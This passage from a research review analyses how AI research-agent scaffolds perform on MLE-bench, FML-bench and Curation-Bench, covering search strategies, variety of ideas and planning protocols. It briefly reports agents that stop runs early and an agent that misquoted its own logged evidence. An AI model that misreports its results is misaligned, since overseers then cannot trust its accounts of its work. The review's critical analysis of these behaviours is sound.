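But these averages cover different sets of problems, because each scaffold failed to produce a valid solution for some. Only three problems have results for all three scaffolds, and on those the shortfalls were 37% for MLAB, 43% for CodeAct and 48% for AIDE, a much smaller spread. MLAB, the most novel scaffold, still did best, but three problems are too few to show a pattern.

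On individual problems, the more novel solution often performs worse. When packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, CodeAct came within 0.3% of the best known answer with a novelty score of only 25, while MLAB scored 50 for novelty and fell 16% short. On an image-classification problem, CodeAct's novelty score was 83, the highest in the comparison, but its solution got almost nothing right. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that poor implementation holds agents back more than a lack of new ideas does.

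This fits the T5 failures, although novelty is different from variety. An agent can repeat one novel idea many times, and a bad method can be novel just because no competent person would submit anything like it. Still, the results suggest that making a scaffold produce more unusual ideas would achieve little without better code.

### Architectures and research directions

Like most benchmarks, a Kaggle competition fixes the problem and leaves only the approach open. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*, OpenAI acknowledges that real problems are often less well defined. Choosing between a convolutional network and a transformer is also fairly routine, since any experienced competitor would consider both.

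Entropy over architectures also leaves out choices that matter more than the architecture. Opus improved its result on the power-grid benchmark by adding the benchmark's error measure to the training objective, and that change alone would not have counted as a new architecture. An agent that tried five training objectives on one network would score zero for variety.

These competitions are also old and public, and Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen related material in training. An agent that picks the right architecture may be reproducing a winning solution from its training data. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that agents earned no medals in most competitions held after 2022. This would fit with training data having helped on older competitions, but newer competitions may also be harder, and human entrants had better tools by then.

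The variety experiments are therefore informative about how an agent should divide its time among standard approaches when a score will show which is best, but they are weak evidence about whether it can think of a good research question or recognise one before running any experiments.

### Scores in late 2026

MLE-bench scores have risen a lot since AIDE's 16.9%. Toledo and colleagues reached 31.6% on all 75 competitions with o3. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% in the standard 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours. The 24-hour score equals the best earlier result in the paper's table, which leaves out submissions that used feedback from the test set. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* lists a higher score, 77.8%, for an agent that combines four models.

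Small gaps between these scores mean little. The two Pro² results come from one run each and differ by four medals. In its *MLE-bench* repository, OpenAI recommends at least three runs, and Toledo and colleagues recommend ten or more because rankings change easily.

Better models explain part of the rise. In *MARS* (2026), AIRA's scaffold had a medal rate of 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Some newer scaffolds also let agents learn from earlier work. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) earned medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions when it started from nothing, and in 77.3% after it had built up a library of skills over several rounds. The extra medals came from that experience, so a single fresh run of the model could not have earned them.

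Repeating a run now adds very little. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), the agent won a medal in at least one of three runs in 72.0% of competitions, while Chen and colleagues list its single-run average as 70.2%. If each run had an independent 70.2% chance in every competition, three runs would succeed about 97% of the time, so most of the remaining failures are evidently in competitions that this agent fails every time.

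Pro² Agent is the most relevant of the new systems to planning. Before it writes a full solution, it runs small diagnostic programs on the data, lists the problems most likely to limit performance, and searches the web for solutions to each. It gives each solution a confidence between 0 and 1. It then tests the solution with the highest priority, which is the confidence divided by one plus the number of earlier attempts on the same problem. A solution with confidence 0.9 for a problem already attempted twice has a priority of 0.3, so the agent would test a solution with confidence 0.4 for a new problem first.

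Chen and colleagues compared Pro² with two simpler agents that used the same models, tools and training budget on MLE-bench Lite. The agent that went straight to coding earned a medal with its first complete solution in 12.1% of runs, compared with 28.8% for the agent that searched the web first and 57.6% for Pro². After five scored solutions, the rates were 30.3%, 36.4% and 66.7%.

This is much stronger evidence for a planning phase than the tree-search experiments provide, because the largest difference appears before the agent has any scores to guide its search. The procedure also gives the model no competition-specific ideas. But it combines planning with a closer look at the data, which AIRA's drafting prompt forbids, so some of the gain may come from better information. More focused web searches may also be more likely to find a published winning solution.

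## Six search strategies run with one model

The Kaggle experiments suggest that an agent does better when its early ideas differ from one another. In October 2025, Zou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the first version of FML-bench, which uses research problems instead of competitions. But in the larger and better controlled version they published in May 2026, a simple greedy agent did as well as the best tree search, and the variety of an agent's solutions had no measurable connection with its results.

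### The first version

In each FML-bench task, the agent gets a public research codebase with a working method and has to improve that method. In one task, a network learns to recognise two new digits at a time, and the agent has to stop it from forgetting the earlier ones. The first version had eight tasks and three agents. The AI Scientist tested many separate ideas, AIDE searched a tree of programs, and Claude Code refined a single line of work. Every agent had three rounds of up to 100 steps, and each step was a change to the code and an experiment.

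The AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on four tasks, and AIDE with the same model had the best result on two. Claude Code's only first place was a tie. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that exploring many ideas works better than concentrating on one. They also measured how varied each agent's programs were. More variety correlated with better results on five of the eight tasks, though they counted correlations with p-values as high as 0.15.

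The comparison was too uneven to support the conclusion. Claude Code ran on a different model, Opus 4.1, and completed only 7% of its steps on average, often because the model itself ended the run. The AI Scientist completed all of its steps. AIDE completed 54% with GPT-5 and 69% with Gemini, partly because the cloud service it depended on sometimes failed. Claude Code had the narrowest search, but it also had by far the shortest runs, which left less time for variety or improvement.

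One of the AI Scientist's four wins is also doubtful. The task was to protect a network against attackers who try to work out whether an image was in its training data. An attacker who guesses at random scores 0.5, so the ideal defence brings the attacker's score to 0.5. But the comparison treated lower scores as better and ranked 0.175 first. Against that defence, an attacker who reversed every guess would score 0.825, slightly above the 0.811 that the attack achieved against the original network.

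A better prompt may not be enough to fix Claude Code's early stopping. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to improve an agent's search by adding a paragraph to the prompt that asked it to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The agent combined several mechanisms sooner, but it still stopped after one shallow pass and its best results did not change. An external loop that could block the agent from finishing produced more search, but one of those runs still ended with the baseline as its answer.

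### What the second version held fixed

The 2026 version has 18 tasks in ten areas, including fairness, privacy and causal inference. Zou and colleagues ran six agents three times on each task, all with GPT-5.4, for 324 runs in all. Each run had 100 steps, and a step now meant one execution of the task's validation command. An agent could therefore think for any length of time between experiments without using up steps.

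All six agents used the same code editor, which took an instruction from the agent in ordinary language, called the model once and applied the change it returned. The benchmark's software also ran the experiments, displayed the scores in one format and kept the test data hidden. At the end of a run, it took the program with the best validation score and tested it once.

Each agent kept its own prompts, memory and rule for choosing what to try next. AIDE, AIRA and both versions of The AI Scientist kept the search methods described earlier. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of the evolutionary system AlphaEvolve, maintains several separate populations of programs, reserves places for programs of different kinds, and occasionally copies the best ones between populations.

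The sixth agent, Autoresearch, was adapted from Karpathy's autoresearch. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the original ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made a small language model train faster. Together, the changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. In Karpathy's version, Claude Code reads a text file of instructions and coordinates the search itself. Zou and colleagues turned those instructions into a fixed program that runs a greedy search and makes a limited number of repairs after a crash, so the model had fewer decisions to make.

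They also removed literature search, plot analysis, automated reviews and paper writing from the agents that had them, to avoid differences caused by outside services. They acknowledge that this may have lowered some agents' scores. Without literature search, no agent could get ideas by reading papers, which is one way a scaffold could improve planning.

These controls are much better than those in most agent comparisons, but they don't isolate the search rule. Agents with different rules also have different prompts and memories, so any of the three could explain a difference in their scores.

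### A greedy loop level with a tree search

For each run, Zou and colleagues divided the improvement over the baseline by the full range of the task's measure, and counted any result below the baseline as zero:

improvement = max(0, (agent − baseline) / |best possible − worst possible|)

On one image-recognition task, for example, the baseline's accuracy is 28.7%, so an agent that reached 53.2% would score 0.245. (Three tasks have no natural worst value, and there the baseline takes its place.)

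The second version of the AI Scientist had the highest average score, 0.193, followed by Autoresearch, by far the simplest of the six, at 0.192. AIDE scored 0.178 and OpenEvolve 0.151, while AIRA and the first AI Scientist both scored 0.132. AIRA, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, was also clearly last when Zou and colleagues counted how often each agent beat each of the others.

The gap between the two leaders and the other agents depends heavily on two tasks, the privacy task and the one about forgetting digits. Without them, the averages of all six agents lie between 0.143 and 0.165, and Autoresearch is level with OpenEvolve. Results on the digits task also varied a lot between rounds. The second AI Scientist averaged 0.349, but its best round reached 0.727.

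The tie between the leaders fits other evidence. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, compared greedy search with simulated annealing, a classical method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end, and with several agents investigating in parallel. On tasks such as tuning a small language model, neither did better than greedy search, and both needed two to three times as many experiments. Li argues that classical search methods were designed for random proposals, whereas a language model's proposals are already informed, so the rule for accepting them matters less. Most of the improvement came in the first round, before any such rule could make much difference.

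### Which measures predicted success

To see how the agents explored, Zou and colleagues converted the code at every valid step into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a model trained on the structure of programs. Programs that work in similar ways get similar embeddings, even if their variables have different names. They then calculated four measures for each run:

- **Spread** is the average distance of the run's programs from their common centre.
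- **Reach** is the greatest distance between any program in the run and the baseline.
- **Uniqueness** is the number of clusters, or families of similar programs, divided by the number of valid steps.
- **Effective dimension** is low if the programs vary mainly along one direction and high if they scatter in many.

The formula for effective dimension is

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. If a run has variances of 9 and 1 in two directions, D = 100/82 = 1.22. If both are 5, D = 100/50 = 2.

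| Agent | Average improvement | Reach | Effective dimension | Families per 100 valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 0.193 | 140 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 111 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 73 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 42 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 0.132 | 123 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 71 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The two leading strategies went far from the baseline in a few consistent directions. OpenEvolve produced the most families of programs but stayed closest to the baseline. Over all 324 runs, improvement had essentially no correlation with the number of families (+0.01) or the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes (−0.01). The first AI Scientist used the most tokens and finished near the bottom.

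Reach and effective dimension did correlate with improvement to a statistically significant degree, at +0.12 and −0.14. Zou and colleagues conclude that distance and focus matter more than the number of different solutions. But correlations this small account for only 1% to 2% of the variation in the agents' ranks. They also combine very different tasks, so reach may be greater on some tasks simply because there is more to gain there. When Zou and colleagues split the tasks into two groups by how much the agents had gained, the correlation for reach fell to +0.04 and +0.03, and neither measure was significant in either group.

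Early success was a better predictor. Runs that beat the baseline sooner tended to finish with higher scores (a correlation of −0.29 with the step of the first improvement). The strongest correlation, +0.78, was with the best validation score so far, averaged over the run, but that average is bound to be high in a run that ends well. Neither result helps much in designing a scaffold, since an early improvement may only mean that the task was easy.

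### Common and rare improvements

Autoresearch's results varied widely around its average. It came first or last on ten of the 18 tasks. Zou and colleagues argue that greedy search does well where improvements are common, because it can take one after another without using experiments on uncertain directions. Where improvements are rare, they argue, a tree or evolutionary search is more likely to find one because it has several starting points.

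They tested this by splitting the tasks at the median of a measure they call opportunity density. On the nine high-density tasks, Autoresearch had the best average of any agent, 0.349. On the nine low-density tasks, it scored 0.035, compared with 0.067 for the second AI Scientist and 0.062 for OpenEvolve.

However, the measure doesn't capture how common improvements are. It takes only the steps that beat the baseline, adds up their gains, and divides the total by the sum of their distances from the baseline, each as a fraction of the run's maximum distance. If ten steps each beat the baseline by 0.1 at half the maximum distance, the density is 1.0/5 = 0.2. If only one step in the whole run does so, the density is 0.1/0.5, which is also 0.2. A high density therefore mostly means that the gains were large. Zou and colleagues also calculated density from the same runs they were trying to explain.

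Most agents took longer to find their first improvement on the low-density tasks, which gives the idea some separate support. The second AI Scientist needed about 21 steps on those tasks and 11 on the others. But Autoresearch's deficit on the low-density tasks comes almost entirely from two of them, the image-recognition task mentioned above and one on learning from unlabelled images. On the other seven low-density tasks, Autoresearch and the second AI Scientist have nearly identical averages.

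### AdaptiveSearch

If the explanation is right, an agent that starts with greedy search and broadens when progress stalls should do better than one that uses only greedy or only broad search. Zou and colleagues built such an agent, AdaptiveSearch, which begins exactly like Autoresearch. Once the best validation score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it switches permanently to developing up to three of the best programs found so far as separate branches, in turn.

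The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from those in the other branches, and a change of settings doesn't count. The scaffold then monitors each branch. If a branch has stalled close to the baseline, the scaffold directs the model towards deeper changes to the algorithm. If a branch has stalled while trying many different directions, it directs the model back to whatever last worked. None of these instructions suggests a specific research idea, so the model still has to come up with the mechanism.

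AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208, ahead of the second AI Scientist at 0.193 and Autoresearch at 0.192. It had the highest average on the low-density tasks, 0.071, which was twice Autoresearch's. On the other tasks it averaged 0.345, just behind Autoresearch.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. A lead of 0.015 over 18 tasks could come from one or two lucky rounds on a task as variable as the one about forgetting digits. Zou and colleagues also developed the agent after seeing the results of the other six and tested it on the same tasks. The agent judges whether a branch is still close to the baseline by using the greatest reach any earlier run achieved on that task, which it would not have on a new problem. On some tasks, the switch hardly depends on detecting a stall. In one, no agent raised test accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points in any round, so the switch would probably happen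 as soon as the rule allowed, just after the halfway point.

A second study, *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026), supports the general idea of adapting the search. Yang and Cao ran four search rules on 12 tasks that involve making programs faster. One model, Qwen3-Coder, proposed every change in a single reply and only the search rule differed, so they held more fixed than Zou and colleagues did. No rule was best on every task. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates and extends them all, often improved fastest at first, while evolutionary search did best where changes frequently crashed the program. The most efficient overall was an adaptive rule that divided 500 experiments among many greedy searches based on each one's progress. It nearly matched the result of knowing the best rule for each task in advance.

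Yang and Cao's greedy search was fairly broad because it ran 64 chains in parallel. Their results therefore don't show how a single greedy agent like Autoresearch would have compared.

### Why the findings on variety conflict

AIRA won fewer medals when Meta researchers reduced variety on purpose, but in the 2026 version of FML-bench, variety had no connection with performance. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in several ways.

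The two studies measured different things. The Meta study counted the architectures an agent planned to use in its first few ideas. Zou and colleagues counted families of finished programs over the whole run, based on all the code the agent was allowed to edit. A new training objective may be an important idea but change only a few lines, so it would hardly move the embedding, while a long, routine rewrite could move it a lot. The family count also has little room to vary. On the low-density tasks, the second AI Scientist's programs formed only one or two families per run.

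The tasks also differ in how much variety helps. In a Kaggle competition, the agent has to write a working program from scratch, and variety helped partly by protecting against code that wouldn't run. In FML-bench, the agent starts from working code and can't score below zero, so having fallback approaches matters much less. GPT-5.4 probably also needs that protection less than DeepSeek R1, the considerably older model in the Meta experiment.

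Finally, the Meta researchers changed how varied the ideas were and observed the effect, whereas Zou and colleagues only compared runs that happened to differ in variety. Zou and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out that more varied ideas would help a given agent. OpenEvolve, for example, might have done even worse with less variety.

The first version of FML-bench provides little evidence for either side. It measures variety with the same formula that the second version uses for spread, and in the second version the correlation between spread and improvement was only +0.09 and not significant. The first version's correlations came from at most 15 runs per task, and a fifth of those were very short Claude Code runs.

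I would therefore rely more on the Meta experiment for the claim that suppressing variety does harm, at least with models that are weaker at programming, and more on the second FML-bench for the claim that exploring more widely gains an agent little on its own.

### Whether simple scaffolds hide ability

On average, GPT-5.4 didn't do much better in elaborate scaffolds than in simple ones, and three of the more elaborate agents did clearly worse than the greedy loop. If simple scaffolds hid a lot of ability, the model should have done much better in the elaborate ones.

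On individual tasks, the scaffold could make a large difference in either direction. On a task to improve a method for learning from unlabelled images, Autoresearch gained only 0.003, while the other five agents gained between 0.066 and 0.113. On the privacy task, Autoresearch scored 0.575, while OpenEvolve, AIRA and the first AI Scientist scored 0.032 or less. The same model could do well on both tasks, so each of these scaffolds hid some of its ability, and the elaborate ones hid at least as much as the simple one.

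The search rule can also affect what the model proposes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that comparing every result with the current best forces an agent into greedy search and visibly changes the hypotheses it proposes. In FML-bench, a PhD student classified a sample of the changes from every run. All six agents mostly changed the training recipe, such as the objective or the optimiser, but the second AI Scientist changed the network's architecture more often, and AIRA and OpenEvolve changed the data more often.

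The per-task results give a rough limit on how much a better choice among these six strategies could raise the average score. Picking the best agent for each task in hindsight gives an average of 0.223, compared with 0.193 for the best single agent, and part of that difference is luck. Running the second AI Scientist three times and keeping its best test score on each task gives 0.245. Chance differences between runs of one agent therefore matter at least as much as the choice of agent.

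The limit applies only to GPT-5.4 and to these strategies. When Zou and colleagues kept Autoresearch and changed the model, Claude Opus 4.6 improved fastest but levelled off early, so it might gain more from a scaffold that broadens the search. None of the six search rules requires the model to compare several ideas before running one, so the study doesn't test a planning phase. An agent with 100 experiments and a quick, reliable score can make many bad choices and still succeed. Yang and Cao point out that experiments in a laboratory or clinic are far more expensive, and an agent that could run only five would depend much more on the quality of each proposal.

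## Optional advice and required planning steps in data selection

None of the agents compared on FML-bench had to justify an idea before running it. A scaffold can encourage this with optional advice or require it with a planning step before each experiment. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Feiyang Kang, Hanze Li and colleagues, June 2026) compares the two approaches on one research problem, choosing training data.

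### Choosing 10,000 examples out of 665,000

The study's benchmark, Curation-Bench, starts from a public collection of about 665,000 examples for training models to answer questions about images. More than half use everyday photographs from COCO. The rest come from VG and GQA (questions about objects in a scene), OCR-VQA (book covers), TextVQA (text in photographs) and a set of conversations without images. The agent picks 10,000 examples to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small vision-language model. The model, the training recipe and the tests stay fixed, so only the selection can change the score.

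In each iteration, the agent looks through the data and its earlier results, writes a script that selects examples, and submits the selection. The benchmark's software checks the selection for overlap with the test questions, trains the model on it, and returns the scores on eight tests and their average. The agent then writes a note on what it learned. A session usually has ten iterations, and its result is the best average score among them.

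The model scores 28.8 without this training and 37.1 with all 665,000 examples. Ten random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and the best scored 32.5.

To study how agents search, Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label every iteration. An iteration can have several of these labels:

- **New policy family:** the agent moves to a different type of strategy, for example from filtering by length to scoring examples by how hard the model finds them.
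- **Grounded:** the agent justifies the change with concrete evidence, such as an earlier run, an error analysis or a paper.
- **Effective:** the score improves.
- **Shallow:** the agent makes a small adjustment with a weak rationale, such as "this helped, so add more".

### Ten steps with an open prompt

With the open prompt, the agent gets the task, the rules and the commands, but no guidance on strategy. The study includes a full session by Claude Code running Opus 4.7:

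| Step | Selection | Score | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance the sources, add text-reading examples, drop text-only ones | 33.06 | New, grounded, effective |
| 2 | Balance the sources, prefer the longest answers | 32.88 | New, shallow |
| 3 | Put back 500 text-only examples | 32.06 | Shallow |
| 4 | Take 2,000 from each of the five image sources | 33.23 | Effective, shallow |
| 5 | More VG and GQA, less COCO and OCR-VQA | 32.56 | Shallow |
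| 6 | 2,500 from COCO, 1,875 from each other image source | 33.63 | Grounded, effective |
| 7 | 3,000 from COCO, 1,750 from each other image source | 32.95 | Grounded |
| 8 | 2,000 from COCO, more OCR-VQA and TextVQA | 33.70 | Grounded, effective |
| 9 | 1,500 from COCO, much more OCR-VQA and VG | 33.02 | Grounded, shallow |
| 10 | 2,000 from COCO, more GQA and TextVQA | 33.74 | Grounded, effective |

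After step 2, the agent only adjusted the proportions of the sources. The score rose by 0.68 points between the first step and the last, but this gain may be mostly luck. In another session, when Claude Code reran a selection policy with a different random seed, the score fell by 0.8.

Opus still scored slightly higher than two published methods designed by people, averaging 33.7 over three sessions against 33.3 for ICONS and 33.2 for ARDS. But the agent's score is the best of ten attempts, chosen on the same tests that produce the final result. ICONS and ARDS had no such feedback, and Kang and colleagues drew the 10,000 examples for these methods at random from larger sets that the methods had selected.

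Agents get stuck on one approach in other fields too. In *Optimizing Expert-Designed Crystal Graph Networks for Band-Gap Prediction* (2026), an agent improving a network that predicts the stiffness of materials reached its lowest error after about 40 experiments. It then ran over 100 more, adjusting settings such as the learning rate and the network's width, but never tried a different kind of network.

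Kang and colleagues call this behaviour rational over a short horizon. Small edits to a working policy keep what the agent has already learned and have a fair chance of a small gain, while a new family takes more work and may fail outright.

### The five conditions

Kang and colleagues then gave the same agent four other sets of instructions. Two added optional advice, either a list of strategies or a library of cards that each summarise a published method and when to use it. The other two added mandatory protocols, one requiring evidence and a hypothesis before each change and the other requiring the agent to adapt a published method each time.

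| Condition | Mean score | Best score | New family | Grounded | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 57% | 47% |
| List of strategies (optional) | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| Paper summaries (optional) | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 70% | 37% |
| Evidence and hypothesis (required) | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 91% | 9% |
| Adapting a published method (required) | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 100% | 0% |

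### Why optional advice changed little

The strategy list had eight approaches, including removing near-duplicates and scoring examples by difficulty. With the list, the agent started new families of approaches more often but scored about the same. Its best policy was again a mixture of sources, this time with only 8,000 examples.

The paper summaries had even less effect on what the agent ran. In the published session that included them, all ten attempts changed the source proportions, the number of examples or the length of the answers, and none implemented a method from the library. Kang and colleagues observe that agents given optional advice often mention more sophisticated approaches in their plans but then carry out the easiest version. They conclude that the agents know about the methods but don't turn them into working policies.

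Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested more directly whether agents leave available knowledge unused in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. They gave agents tasks and a library of skills, which are files of instructions like the paper cards. The agents saw each skill's name and description and decided whether to open the file. When the library also held 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents opened only 27.4% of the relevant ones while working, though the same models picked out 73.9% when choosing skills was their only task.

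This is good evidence that the usual set-up hides an ability, because the models and the library were the same and only the timing of the choice differed. Telling agents to consider the skills before starting work recovered part of that ability. On a subset of ten tasks, this instruction raised the share of relevant skills they opened from 18.6% to 44.6%. The share was 50.4% when a separate step first narrowed the library to at most five skills. Across all the tasks, this narrowing raised the success rate from 38.6% to 51.6%.

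The problem occurs in more than one scaffold. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested eight leading models in two scaffolds and found no combination of model and scaffold that used optional skills reliably.

However, recognising that a spreadsheet task calls for the spreadsheet skill is much easier than choosing a research direction. Each of Liu and colleagues' tasks came with skills known to be relevant, while nobody knew in advance which paper would help on Curation-Bench. Their result explains why an agent might not read a library, but it doesn't show whether the agent would choose well from it after reading it.

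### Required evidence and a hypothesis

The first binding protocol required the agent to write an observation citing concrete evidence, a hypothesis, the expected effect, and a minimal change to the policy before each change. The agent also had to log what went wrong and what to investigate next, and the protocol banned a list of trivial strategies.

The agent's notes improved, with shallow iterations dropping from 47% to 9%, but its mean score fell from 33.7 to 32.9, and even the best session scored below the open-prompt average.

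One of the published plans suggests why. The agent proposed moving 200 of the 10,000 examples from book covers to photographs. It cited three earlier runs in which the score on one test had dropped, argued that captions from a third source had caused the drops, and predicted that the overall score would rise by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The overall score rose by 0.2. The change affected only 2% of the data, even though the argument for it reads like careful research. The predicted gain was also far smaller than the 0.8 points the score had dropped with a new random seed earlier in the same session. The agent also misquoted its evidence, giving the test score from one earlier run as 26.0 when its own log recorded 28.7.

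The protocol probably encouraged such small steps. It called for a minimal change, and an agent that must cite its earlier runs will tend to propose something close to them. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* worked under similar rules. It had to change one variable at a time and give a written motivation grounded in the literature, but it still searched greedily.

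Requiring a hypothesis doesn't always limit an agent's progress. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, also had agents choose training data, and every plan had to state a hypothesis, a mechanism and the conditions for rejecting it. But a plan could open a new direction, or challenge or combine earlier ones. In mathematics, the average score that guided the agents' search rose from 45.6% for the first strategies to 54.4% at the end. On four tests that the agents never saw, the chosen strategy beat random selection by an average of 5.85 points, although later gains in the search did not always carry over to such tests. Ding and colleagues did not test the hypothesis requirement separately, so it may not have contributed to the gains.

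The model matters as well. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that when materials science agents had to follow a cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and revised belief, more capable models made deeper use of it.

### Required adaptation of a published method

The second protocol used the same library of papers as the optional condition. At the start of a session, the agent had to read at least three cards in each of four categories. For every attempt, it then had to cite a card, explain why the method applied, and adapt the method's procedure to the available data. Before returning to a category, the agent had to try one method from each of the others.

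In the best session, the first five methods all scored below 32.19, the score of the random selection the agent had started from. They included removing near-duplicates, asking a language model to rate quality, and grouping similar questions. An agent free to choose would probably have gone back to adjusting source proportions.

The sixth attempt drew on EL2N, a measure of how badly a partly trained network gets an example wrong. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as

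EL2N(x, y) = E‖p(x) − y‖₂

where p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the possible answers, y has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and E is the average over several training runs. Suppose there are three possible answers and the first is correct. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an error of √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.37. If it gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the error is 1.21. Paul and colleagues showed that a network could learn from only the higher-scoring half of a standard image collection without losing accuracy.

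The agent used a substitute that needed less computation. It ran the untrained LLaVA model once over 50,000 examples and kept the 10,000 whose text the model predicted worst (those with the highest loss). The score rose to 33.71, but results on two of the tests fell, and the agent suspected that some of the hardest examples were corrupt. It then tried examples of medium difficulty, which did no better than a random selection, and after that a more varied set of hard examples, which scored 33.70.

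For the ninth attempt, it calculated the loss on the assistant's answers separately from the loss on the whole conversation. It kept examples with a high total loss but removed the 5% whose answers the model found hardest to predict, since those were likely to be incoherent. This policy scored 34.86, the best result in the comparison. It also beat ICONS (34.5) and ARDS (34.1) when they had 100,000 examples.

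### How much of the gain could be luck

Under required adaptation, the mean rose by only 0.3 points, from 33.7 to 34.0. The study reports the number of sessions only for the open prompt, which had three. If required adaptation also had three, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, so the gain could easily be chance. By the same calculation, the 0.8-point drop under required evidence is more than three times its standard error. The harm from required evidence is therefore better established than the benefit from required adaptation.

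Required adaptation also made results less predictable, with sessions ranging from 32.6, about the same as the best random selection, to 34.9. The printed range for the open prompt is 32.5 to 34.0, but the lower figure must be an error, because three sessions that average 33.7 with a maximum of 34.0 cannot include one below about 33. A wide spread is useful to a researcher who can run several sessions and keep the best, but a disadvantage to one who can run only a single session.

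Scores on the individual tests help separate the real effect from luck. All four policies that picked high-loss examples scored between 53.8 and 57.8 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test. No other policy in the five published Claude Code sessions exceeded 51.6, so selecting hard examples clearly changed what the model learned. The benefit of the final filter is much less certain. Most of the rise from 33.71 to 34.86 came from one test, LLaVA-Bench, where the score rose from 32.7 to 40.4. Scores on that test are erratic, ranging from 32.8 to 39.0 in the last eight steps of the open-prompt session above, when the agent was only adjusting proportions. The tenth attempt kept the filter but drew on a larger pool and forced more variety, and it scored 33.72.

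Results with other models are mixed. Codex's best score was 33.5 under the open prompt, 34.3 under required adaptation and 33.0 under required evidence, the same pattern as with Claude Code. But Codex's winning policy was very different from Claude Code's, filtering the data as little as possible and deliberately keeping noisy examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 34.2 with only the open prompt, above Opus's mean with required adaptation.

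When Kang and colleagues extended sessions to as many as 50 iterations, average scores kept rising under both the open prompt and required adaptation. The best score under required adaptation still came within the first ten iterations. The extra iterations mainly helped the weaker sessions, narrowing the gap between them and the stronger ones.

### Where the winning policy came from

No human designed the exact combination of two loss-based filters, as Kang and colleagues' project page states, but people had already published both main ideas. Paul and colleagues had reported that leaving out the highest-scoring examples improves accuracy, especially when some labels are wrong or only a small part of the data is kept. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) found that the highest-scoring examples in text collections are also mostly noise. The agent's own contribution was to measure noise on the answers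 alone, which is sensible engineering. It presented this as an adaptation of a paper on writing better image captions, though that is a fairly loose reading of the paper.

Required adaptation did better than optional summaries with the same library, so if the difference is real, it comes from the rules. But the required condition changed several rules at once (reading the cards in full, citing one each time, rotating through the categories, avoiding trivial strategies and keeping fuller logs), and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which mattered. The labels don't help either, because an agent that must cite a new method each time will nearly always count as grounded and often as starting a new family. These percentages therefore mostly measure whether the agent followed the instructions.

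I think the session reveals some ability that the open prompt left unused. Opus could turn a published method into a working policy, use the test scores to work out what was wrong with it, and repair it. It did none of this in the published open-prompt session. But it didn't show good judgement about which method to try. The ideas came from papers, and its first five choices were worse than picking at random. It reached the sixth because the scaffold's rules kept it from settling on something easier.

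Kang and colleagues say the agent showed that it could execute and adapt a method, but not that it could discover one. They recommend reporting results at several levels of guidance, from an open instruction to a fully scripted pipeline, because open and heavily guided tasks measure different abilities.

A fairer test of the agent's own judgement would keep the rule about changing approach but remove the papers. The agent would have to move to a different family at each step, using only what the model already knows. The required-evidence condition had no paper library, but it demanded minimal changes, which discouraged the agent from switching families. A binding rule can leave the ideas to the agent. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a supervising model holds each agent to its approved research direction for at least 60 of the system's time steps and may not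 suggest topics or code changes. That rule makes agents persist, whereas Curation-Bench's rule makes them change approach, but both kinds need enforcing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers asked agents to spend a minimum time exploring, and the agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

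## Giving idea generation and planning to a separate agent

Even with a required planning step, one agent still thinks of ideas, writes the code and interprets the results. Developers can also give idea generation and planning to a separate agent, so that the agent proposing a direction doesn't have to deal with crashes and error messages. If models can produce better ideas than they do while coding, this separation should reveal them.

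### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, completely separates generating ideas from running experiments. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested tests, and people run the experiments. The first version consisted of several agents built on one model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions.

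A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and a reflection agent reviews each one for correctness and novelty. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs. For the most promising ones, it simulates a debate between scientists before picking a winner. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the best hypotheses. It adds its versions to the pool as new hypotheses, so a bad revision can't replace a good original. Another agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

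The comparisons form a tournament with Elo ratings, as in chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula for the chance that A wins is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

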